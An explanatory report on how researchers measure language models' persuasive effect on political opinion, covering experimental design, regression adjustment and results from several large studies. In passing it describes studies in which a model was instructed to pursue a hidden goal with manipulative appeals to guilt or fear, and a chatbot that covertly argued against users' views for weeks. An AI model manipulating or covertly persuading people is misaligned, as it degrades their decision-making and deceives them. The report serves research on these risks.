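# Measuring the persuasive influence of language models: immediate opinion change and longer-run effects

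## What does it mean to measure a chatbot's influence on opinion?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and a chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. Since about 2023, researchers have run experiments to measure how much a conversation with a chatbot can change what people think about politics, health or money. Most of these experiments follow the same plan. A participant might read a statement about the minimum wage, rate her agreement with it from 0 to 100, chat for about ten minutes with a model that the researchers have instructed to persuade her, and then rate the statement again. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 77,000 British adults for experiments of this kind, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

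Suppose the woman's rating goes from 40 to 52. Researchers need to know what the scale records and how far her rating would have moved anyway before they can attribute those 12 points to the chatbot's influence on her opinion. If the concern is elections rather than surveys, they also need to know whether she would have had the conversation without being paid.

### What the rating records

This report distinguishes beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which everyday speech conflates. A belief is something a person thinks is true, such as that a higher minimum wage costs jobs. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something. The 0 to 100 rating records this, usually as agreement with a statement of policy. An intention is what the person means to do, such as vote for a party that promises the increase, and behaviour is what the person then does. A change in one doesn't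 necessarily change the next. Someone may come to accept that the increase would cost some jobs and still favour it as strongly as before, because she cares more about the pay of those who keep theirs. Many people also favour a cause for decades without signing a petition or donating money.

Published papers use these words more loosely. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call their 0 to 100 rating a belief, although in the health task it records which of two food supplements a participant prefers. Papers also draw the line between intention and behaviour in different places. The DeepMind study reports as behaviour whether participants said they would sign a petition for a fictional civic organisation. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues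 (2026) also report petition signing as behaviour, but they used real petitions and counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and an email address, and pressed the button. David Rand, a senior author of the British experiments and of a related study of voters in three countries, made a similar distinction when discussing the voter results in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), where he separated what people say they would do in an election from an actual vote.

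Some evaluators have asked raters how persuasive a text seems instead of measuring how much it changes people's opinions. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such ratings rarely correlate with actual opinion change, and they criticise OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 model for relying on them.

### Persuasion and manipulation

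Much of this research uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could in principle resist. This excludes coercion by threats. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, or causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for the benign kind, which means giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

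Both definitions depend on how an opinion changes, but the rating measures only how much it changes. Two people may each move from 40 to 52, one because the model gave her an accurate figure about wages that she had never seen, the other because it gave him an invented figure or implied that only a selfish person could disagree. The invented figure is the difficult case because it looks to him like a reason he can inspect. Unless he checks it, he will describe his change of mind as rational. Hackenburg and colleagues had to check 466,769 factual claims in the transcripts to learn how much of what their models told people was true, because the opinion ratings could not show this.

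In DeepMind's experiments, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in each conversation, and in one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses in that condition contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% when the model was given the goal but not told to manipulate. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups of participants in how often they changed their opinion or took the action on offer. This does not prove that the effects were equal, and the techniques were counted by another language model. Still, anyone who saw only the participants' answers could not have reliably told which group had faced the more manipulative chatbot. The team calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the changes may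 come from manipulative cues, ordinary argument or both.

Reading the transcripts can help distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client about his body. The distinction also doesn't determine whether the outcome is good. In another of their examples, someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A large change score is therefore not in itself a sign of harm, and a small one does not rule out manipulation.

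### Why a before-and-after change is not an effect

Some of the woman's movement from 40 to 52 might have happened without any persuasion. People answer the same question a little differently when asked twice, and someone whose first answer was unusually extreme tends to give a milder second one. Thinking about wages for ten minutes may also shift a person's view, whatever the model writes. She may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

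The effect of a chatbot conversation on a person's opinion is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her opinion rating after the conversation and Y(0) is the rating she would have given at that same moment without it. Nobody can observe both ratings, because she either had the conversation or did not.

Experimenters get round this by comparing groups. They let chance decide who talks to the persuading model (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group), a procedure known as random assignment. A coin toss has no connection with a person's age, party, stubbornness or mood, so large groups formed in this way are alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to record. The control group's average can then stand in for the missing Y(0):

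*immediate effect = average rating in the treatment group right after the conversation − average rating in the control group at the same stage*

Suppose both groups start at 45, the treatment group finishes at 57, and the control group finishes at 48. The treatment group rises 12 points, but the immediate effect is 9, because the control group rises 3 points without any persuasion. If the control group had also finished at 57, the effect would be zero, even if many people in the treatment group sincerely reported that the chatbot had changed their minds.

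The opening rating is still useful because it lets researchers adjust for where each person began, which makes the estimate more precise, and look separately at people who started out opposed. But these experiments can't measure the effect on a particular person. An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that one person in ten moved by 90 and the rest didn't move.

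What the control group does also matters. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In a study of opinion on immigration by Chen and colleagues, it watched an unrelated video. In the DeepMind study, it read information cards that argued for one side, so the results compare the chatbot with one-sided reading material. A result of zero there could mean that the chatbot changed many people's opinions and the cards changed them just as much.

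### From capability to impact

A well-run experiment in which people talk with a chatbot gives a good estimate of how far the conversation moves their opinions. This measures capability, meaning how persuasive a system can be when someone listens. People who worry about elections usually want to know about impact, meaning how much chatbots change opinion in the world, but a single number is often used for both.

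Chen and colleagues explain the gap with a model of persuasion that the political scientist John Zaller set out in 1992, in which a voter has to receive a message before she can accept or reject it. Experiments with chatbots test acceptance, and they ensure reception by paying people to talk to the chatbot. Political campaigns spend large sums on advertising, doorstep canvassing and phone banks just to get voters' attention, and a chatbot with a political purpose would also have to get their attention.

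Getting from capability to impact therefore means following a chain, and each link needs evidence of its own:

1. Exposure: how many people have a conversation that could move their opinion, and what sort of people they are.
2. Immediate effect: how far their opinion has moved when the conversation ends.
3. Retention: what share of that effect is still present when researchers survey the same people again later.
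4. Behaviour: whether anyone signs, gives or votes differently as a result.
5. Sum over a population: what remains after adding everyone up, including people who never had such a conversation and people whom a rival's chatbot pulled the other way.

An example with invented figures shows how much a chatbot's effect on national opinion depends on how many people talk to it. If a conversation has an immediate effect of 10 points, 40% of that effect lasts a month, and one adult in a hundred has the conversation, then average opinion in the country ends up 10 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.04 points from where it would otherwise have been, which no poll could detect. If half of all adults have the conversation, the difference is 2 points, even though the chatbot is equally persuasive in both cases.

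Even this calculation assumes that people who would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot respond like people whom researchers paid to do it, that each person has only one conversation, and that nobody repeats the argument to a friend. It also can't be used to estimate effects on behaviour, because opinion is measured in points on a scale and behaviour in signatures or votes, and there seems to be no fixed way to convert one into the other. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared different versions of their chatbot, the versions that changed opinion most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures.

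### Influence that the usual tests pass over

In the standard experiment, researchers tell a model to argue for a position and then ask people about that position. At least two kinds of influence don't require such an argument. Framing means influencing people's judgement of an issue by choosing which aspects to present and stress. Agenda-setting means influencing which issues people consider important, rather than what they think about them.

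Suppose a chatbot turned every question about the economy towards inflation and hardly ever mentioned pay. The woman in the example might go on rating the minimum-wage statement at 40 for years, while the minimum wage came to matter less to how she votes. Asking her to rate the statement again would not reveal this change. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion broadly enough to include such cases. Its definition covers shifts in attention and attempts to make certain topics appealing or unpleasant to think about, as well as efforts to convince a particular person of a particular belief.

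### Three views of the short-term results

One view is that the short-term results are a sound measure of persuasive capability. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, called the large experiments methodologically strong and their central result robust. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses similar experimental conversations to rank chatbots against champion debaters and professional canvassers.

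Others hold that the same results overstate impact, because almost nobody outside a study has to sit through a persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points to the lack of evidence that AI persuasion is working in real politics. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects large effects, but small effects spread over many private conversations would also produce little visible evidence. This view seems compatible with the claim about capability, and some researchers accept both. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say that perhaps the most important limit on the practical impact of their findings is whether people will sustain demanding political conversations outside a survey.

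The remaining view is that short-term experiments miss the kinds of influence that matter most, such as the slow effects of long use and changes in what people pay attention to. El-Sayed and colleagues argue, for example, that prolonged interaction allows persuasion in small steps, some of which the user may never notice. This view conflicts with the charge of overstatement, since unmeasured influence could be larger than the measured kind. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slow persuasion with a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved far less than after one openly persuasive conversation, which counts against the fear of gradual persuasion, at least for the single economic policy in the experiment. However, the chatbot was still arguing a case, and a change in which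 issues its users thought important would be a different outcome from a change in their opinion of the policy.

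## How does a standard persuasion experiment arrive at its number?

The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a good example of the procedure because they were the largest of their kind when they appeared in 2025, and later studies have reused much of their design. Across three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, nineteen language models tried to persuade participants in conversations covering 707 political positions.

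### From recruitment to the second rating

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It excluded anyone who failed a short writing test, presumably because participants needed to be able to type sensible replies in a chat. The rest read a consent form saying they might talk with an AI model, and gave some basic facts about themselves. They received a fixed fee, and those who chatted could leave after two turns and still collect it. A turn is one message from the participant and one reply.

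Software randomly assigned each person a political issue. For the first batch of conversations, the researchers chose ten positions with middling public support, because when nearly everybody agrees with a statement, ratings cluster near 100 and even a very persuasive chatbot has little room to raise them. Later conversations used a list of 697 positions, balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning ones.

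The participant then rated her agreement with three statements about the issue, each from 0 to 100, and briefly explained in writing why she held her view. Three statements give a steadier measure than one because a slip or an unusual reading of one statement affects the result less.

The studies also randomly assigned participants to talk with a persuading model or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For those who talked with a persuading model, software randomly chose the model, its strategy and whether it would see information about the participant. In two of the studies, another group instead read a 200-word persuasive message, which moved opinion less than a conversation did.

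Each model was instructed to persuade the participant of a fixed position and was given one of eight strategies. These included supplying plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories, and drawing out the participant's own views before arguing. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. The position stayed the same whatever the participant already thought, so a model might spend nine minutes arguing for a tax rise with someone who had already rated it at 85. The average effect includes such participants, even though they can't move much further.

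Conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven. Participants then answered the three items again, explained any change in their ratings, answered questions about the conversation and read an explanation of the study.

Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants, depending on the batch, left after random assignment but before the second rating. Even a few departures can distort the comparison. If people leave because the chatbot annoys them, those who remain in the treatment group are unusually receptive, and the effect looks larger than it is. The researchers found some signs that the dropout rate differed between conditions, so they repeated the analysis with each missing second rating replaced by that person's first rating, which assumes that the opinions of those who left didn't change. The main results stayed essentially the same.

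### From two ratings to one estimate

Hackenburg and colleagues usually compare the treatment and control groups with a regression, a method that fits an equation to the data, so that they can use the first rating as well as the second:

*Y₂ = a + τT + bY₁ + e*

Y₂ is a person's second rating and Y₁ her first. T is 1 if she was in the treatment group and 0 if she was in the control group. The number b describes how closely second ratings follow first ratings, a is a constant, and e is the part of her second rating that the equation doesn't explain. The immediate effect is τ (tau), the average difference in second ratings between treated and untreated people who gave the same first rating. Ordinary least squares estimates a, τ and b by minimizing the sum of the squared errors.

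Four invented people show why the first rating helps:

| Person | Group | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | control | 20 | 23 |
| Ben | control | 70 | 73 |
| Carol | treatment | 20 | 32 |
| Dev | treatment | 70 | 82 |

The control group averages 48 at the end and the treatment group 57, so the effect is 9 points. With only the second ratings, that difference could easily be put down to luck, because the ratings within each group are 50 points apart. The first ratings remove this doubt because they account for all of the scatter. Carol and Ann started at the same rating, and Carol ended 9 points higher. Dev and Ben also started at the same rating, and Dev ended 9 points higher.

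Real answers are less tidy, but the same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each group has 400 people, that second ratings have a standard deviation (their typical spread) of 25 points, and that first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true effect if researchers could rerun the experiment many times. Without the first ratings it is

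*√(25²/400 + 25²/400) ≈ 1.8 points.*

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 such experiments. Here the interval is 5.5–12.5 points. Adjusting for first ratings in the regression reduces the unexplained spread from 25 points to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points. The standard error therefore falls to about 1.1, and the interval narrows to 6.9–11.1 points. Without the first ratings, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group instead of 400 to get the same precision.

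Because participants were assigned to groups at random, both calculations would average out to the true effect over many repetitions, but they can give slightly different answers in a single experiment. Suppose the treatment group happens to start 2 points higher than the control group and finishes 10.6 points higher. With b at 0.8, the regression subtracts 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points for the starting difference and gives an effect of 9 points. Subtracting the full 2 points would overcorrect, because people who begin with extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle.

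The adjustment corrects only for chance differences in participants' initial ratings. If participants raise their ratings to please the researchers, the estimated effect includes that increase.

### The British results

The immediate effect averaged 9.4 points across all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. In the third study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the largest effect among the unmodified models, at 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 followed at 10.5, Grok-3 at 9.1, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 8.6.

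The samples were large enough to tell fairly similar models apart. If GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o were equally persuasive, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur only about four times in a thousand. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model is associated with an effect 1.6 points larger, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.1. Yet the two versions of GPT-4o differed by about 3 points despite having the same scale, as far as outsiders can estimate. The difference seems to come from the later stages of training, when a developer shapes how the model behaves.

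### Two chatbots pulling in opposite directions

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues used a similar procedure to study three national elections. The 2,306 people in the American sample placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also each picked the policy issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, and wrote why it mattered and how the candidates differed on it. The researchers gave these answers to the model.

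The model was then randomly assigned to argue for Harris or for Trump, and it exchanged messages with the participant for three rounds. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained in the debriefing that it had been trying to persuade them. The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and used Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre as the candidates, while the Polish one had 2,118 and used Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

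These three experiments had no neutral control group. The researchers compared people who had talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who had talked to the other's, so the result measures how far apart the two opposed chatbots moved similar voters. In the United States the gap was 2.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7). With the standard instructions, which told the model to argue from facts, the gap was 10.0 points in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2).

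The Canadian figure of 10 points is the gap between two groups whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates, while the British 9.4 is the effect of one chatbot arguing for one side. In Canada, people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot moved 4.6 points towards Carney, and people who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved 5.2 points towards Poilievre. In Poland, each chatbot moved its audience about 5.2 points. These are before-and-after changes, so some of the movement might have happened anyway, although anything that shifted both groups equally in the same direction would not affect the gap. The better comparison with the British 9.4 is therefore about 5 points, for a choice between candidates rather than agreement with a policy.

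The American gap was much smaller partly because half of the American participants discussed a personal quality, such as integrity, while everyone in Canada and Poland discussed policy. The coefficients that Lin and colleagues report imply a gap of about 3.8 points for the American policy conversations and 1.9 for the conversations about personal qualities. Even the gap for policy conversations was much smaller than the gaps in Canada and Poland.

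Most of the rest may come from how settled American opinions already were, since most Americans had already formed a view of Trump. The regression, which relies mainly on the first rating, accounts for 94% of the variation in the second rating in the American data, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland.

Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject on which fewer people are likely to have a firm opinion. Among 193 people who started between 20 and 80 on the scale, the chatbots for and against the measure produced a gap of 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5). This result makes it more plausible that familiarity explains the difference between countries, but it doesn't prove it, because the group left out people with strong views, which would enlarge the gap on any subject.

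Without the first rating, the interval around the American experiment's estimate of 2.9 points would have been about four times as wide, running from roughly −0.6 to 6.3. Because that range includes zero, the researchers could not have ruled out that the chatbots had no effect.

Right after the conversation, participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher (1.7 to 4.4) among those who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked with the pro-Trump one.

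### Chatbots against people

An effect of 9 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled human could achieve in the same kind of chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, the revised version of a paper from June 2026) reports three attitude experiments that tested this with British participants. Each participant rated one of ten policy positions, chatted by text and rated the position again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

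As participants arrived, software matched each one with a human persuader, a persuading AI or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The last group was an active control: its members also talked to a chatbot, so comparing against them comes closer to isolating persuasion than comparing against people who had no conversation. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

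The human persuaders came from four pools. The first was 132 ordinary Prolific workers. The second was 87 contestants from a four-round persuasion tournament the team ran, which had 1,154 entrants and from which roughly the top tenth were invited. The third was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

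One debater might hold twenty conversations, and many participants came back for several sessions, so the conversations were not independent. Twenty chats with one gifted debater provide less information about debaters in general than one chat with each of twenty debaters. The researchers therefore added terms to the regression to account for some persuaders being better than others and some participants being easier to move. They also adjusted for the issue and for how many conversations the participant had already had. Otherwise the calculation follows the same logic as the 2025 British one.

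| Persuader | Conversations | Immediate effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 1,108 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Tournament winners | 993 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 1,081 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. This was 8.2 points larger than the ordinary workers' effect (6.7 to 9.7), 5.9 larger than the canvassers' (4.3 to 7.5) and 5.6 larger than the tournament winners' (4.1 to 7.1). It was 4.6 points larger than the uncoached debaters' effect (3.1 to 6.1) when the researchers pooled the AI's results from all three experiments, and 6.0 larger (4.6 to 7.4) when they used only the experiment with those debaters. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to argue with facts.

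Even the most persuasive humans don't seem to have outperformed the AI's average. The team estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, with debaters who returned for coaching counted twice. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

Dropout is a possible weakness here too. About 5% of participants left before the second rating, and in the first two experiments the rate was lower in the AI and control groups. The AI's lead stayed above zero when the researchers recalculated it under worst-case assumptions about who had left.

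### What happened when the AI had to slow down

Forty-three of the debaters tried again after coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed opinions, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have made no difference. The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

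Another condition in the same experiment handicapped the AI instead. The researchers delayed its replies to match human writing speed and asked it for shorter messages. In the first experiment, the AI had averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the human debaters had written about 54 words and taken about 95 seconds.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, some writing too much and others too little. So each day the researchers recalculated the length to ask for:

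*new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)*

E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of planned conversations already complete, and M is the model's average message length so far. If E is 51 words and M is 57 words at the halfway point, the target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In practice, the slowed AI averaged 55 words per message, with a delay of 92 seconds.

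The slowed AI no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so a small advantage for either side remains possible. The full-speed AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version (2.8 to 5.5). Conversations with both versions lasted about the same number of turns, so longer exchanges do not explain the full-speed AI's advantage.

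Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the amount of information the AI can deliver. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The handicap also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how much they had enjoyed the chat or felt understood. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the handicap changed speed and length together, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so the experiment can't show which of the three matters most.

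The tie also limits what we can conclude from the ranking about human persuaders in other settings. The canvassers and debaters had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not start a message while waiting for a reply. A canvasser on a doorstep speaks much faster than she types, and can be seen and heard. The AI was the better persuader in a text chat between strangers, which is also where campaigns would be most likely to use AI.

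### Whether other researchers find the same

The British studies and the election study share several authors, so evidence from other researchers is valuable. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments that tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in the United States. In the first, the chatbots argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition or against a $15 minimum wage. The control groups watched an unrelated video or, in some minimum-wage cases, saw a blank page.

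The researchers measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their figures are not points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. The conversations raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points (standard error 0.9) and opposition to the minimum-wage increase by 13.6 percentage points (standard error 0.7). A short campaign-style video raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots outperformed the video in this comparison, as Chen and colleagues report, but the video lasted no more than a minute and the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words.

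Large immediate effects have therefore appeared in several countries, with many models, against different control groups and from more than one research team, so they are unlikely to be a fluke of one sample or one way of analysing the data. However, all of these experiments measured the effect of assigned exposure, meaning that researchers paid people to take part and decided who would talk to a persuasive chatbot. The fee brought participants to the conversation but does not fully explain their behaviour, since those in the British experiments of 2025 could have left after two turns and stayed for seven on average.

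## How much do design choices change the estimate?

Design choices, such as the subject and the participants, can change the estimate more than the choice of model does. In the work of Lin and colleagues, rival chatbots produced a gap of 2.9 points in the American presidential race and 22.7 points on a Massachusetts ballot question, where the choice of participants was also narrower. In the last of the British experiments of 2025, the most and least persuasive unmodified models differed by about 3 points, and several common design choices change the result by more than that.

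### The comparison group

A control group may have no conversation (a passive control) or chat about a neutral topic (an active control). Ten minutes of chatting might tire participants or make them more agreeable, and a comparison with a passive group counts any resulting change in their answers as persuasion. An active control will therefore usually give a slightly lower estimate. The difference is probably small for opinions about policy, because a chat about holidays gives participants no reason to change their minds about the minimum wage. But most studies include only one kind of control group, so there is little direct evidence of how large the difference is. The estimate can fall much further if the control group reads arguments for the same position, as in DeepMind's experiments.

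Some studies have no control group that goes without persuasion, and report how far participants moved from their first rating. This can overstate persuasion, especially when the chatbot always argues against the participant's starting view, as it did for nearly everyone in two American experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Suppose that, without any persuasion, ratings average 50, with a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings. People who first answer 80 will then average 74 the second time, because some of them gave a first answer that was unusually high for them. If a chatbot had argued for the other side, the study would wrongly count those 6 points as persuasion. Averaged across all participants, the error would be about 4 points, or about 1 point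 if the correlation were 0.95.

In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, participants who received no warning about AI persuasion moved 8.4 points on average (95% interval 0.5 to 16.3). The researchers say this figure does not measure persuasion alone, because it also includes drift. Drift affects warned and unwarned participants equally, so comparing the two groups avoids the problem.

### Conversation or static text

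Many earlier studies had participants read a short text written by a model. In British experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. The difference was 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. These results are often quoted as conversation being 41% and 52% more persuasive, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. Studies that use static text will therefore underestimate the opinion change the same model could produce in conversation by roughly a third.

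The conversations contained far more text than the messages, so the comparison doesn't show that the back-and-forth itself made them more persuasive. The weaker results of the slowed AI in the 2026 contest suggest that the amount of information explains a good part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that some smaller studies found no advantage for conversation.

The instructions given to the model also change the estimate. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than this simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories. The British average of 9.4 points includes conversations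 that used these weaker techniques, so a study that uses only the fact-based instruction should produce a higher estimate. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

### The choice of issues

To study what strengthens or weakens persuasion, researchers need issues on which people can be persuaded. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, therefore chose four policies that Americans rarely discuss or divide over, including drug imports and pay for college athletes. A single AI-written message moved opinion by 9.7 points, more than the British messages did. The obscure subjects may be one reason, although the 9.7 points is a before-and-after change and the British figures are differences from a control group.

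In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used 60 British policy positions that had produced fairly large effects in the 2025 experiments, along with the fact-based instruction and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Participants who received no special disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. The earlier average was 9.4, but the issues, the instruction, the model and the comparison all changed, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots became more persuasive in a year. They acknowledge that their result applies only to issues on which AI persuasion works.

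The debaters in the 2026 contest picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. This should have helped the humans, so the AI's lead is unlikely to come from topics that suited the models. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points depending on the position. A study that used only one position could have reported a lead three times as large as a study that used another.

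### Which participants count, and how far they can move

In the 2025 British experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants but 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. If half of the participants initially disagreed, the average effect among the rest would be only 3.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and use of personal information. They used one part of the data to choose the best combinations and another to estimate their effect, because the top result in a large comparison tends to be partly due to chance, and using the same data for both steps would overstate the effect. The estimate was 15.9 points for all participants and, in the preprint, 26.5 points for those who were initially opposed.

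People who oppose a policy move more partly because they have more room on the scale, and the same limit affects comparisons between persuaders. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. They suggest that the limited room at the top of the scale may explain part of the difference. A study that uses a popular policy may therefore make persuaders look similar even if some are much better than others.

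Some results give the share of opponents who changed sides. In the 2026 contest, 48% of people who had initially opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The 48% probably includes some people near the middle of the scale who would have crossed it without any persuasion. The difference of 16.5 percentage points between AI and human persuaders is more informative because such crossings occur in both groups.

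Press coverage often quotes the result for a subgroup. In the think-tank article *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The 2.9-point result from the same experiment compares the two chatbots across the whole American sample. The subgroup result is more useful to a campaign trying to convert its opponents' voters, but an estimate of the effect on national opinion has to include everyone, even people who already agreed.

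### Asking for an opinion beforehand

A first rating makes an estimate much more precise, but it might also change the second rating. Someone who has just answered 40 may hesitate to answer 52 a few minutes later because she wants to seem consistent. Being asked twice may also help her guess the study's purpose, which could instead move her second answer further from 40 (a demand effect).

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs that ask for opinions once with designs that ask repeatedly. Across six studies, the results were generally the same, but asking repeatedly gave much greater precision. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reported a larger test with 13,163 Americans, in which asking beforehand made effects slightly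 but consistently smaller. The paper still recommends asking beforehand in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the distortion.

The earlier example with 400 people in each group, where the first ratings cut the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.1, shows why. The typical total error, counting both distortion and chance, is

*√(distortion² + standard error²)*

Asking beforehand therefore gives the better estimate unless it changes the effect by more than about √(1.77² − 1.06²) = 1.4 points, or 16% of a true effect of 9 points. With 4,000 people in each group, the limit falls to about 0.45 points, or 5%. Larger samples reduce the chance error but not the distortion, so asking beforehand is less useful in very large studies.

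Both teams tested brief treatments, such as telling people that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget. A chatbot conversation lasts longer, and in some studies it begins with participants explaining the rating they just gave, so the distortion could be larger. If participants mainly feel pressure to stay consistent with their first rating, published estimates of AI persuasion are a little too low.

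### What participants know about the chatbot

Several governments want people to know when they are reading or talking to AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to disclose this to users. If disclosure made people more sceptical, experiments that omit it would overstate how persuasive AI will be under these rules.

In 2024, Gallegos and colleagues tested whether authorship labels change a message's persuasive effect on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author. The AI label changed the message's effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). The message moved people 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, but the interval ran from 2.9 points less to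 0.8 points more. Participants don't seem to have ignored the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. In the group without a label, only 31% thought AI had written the message.

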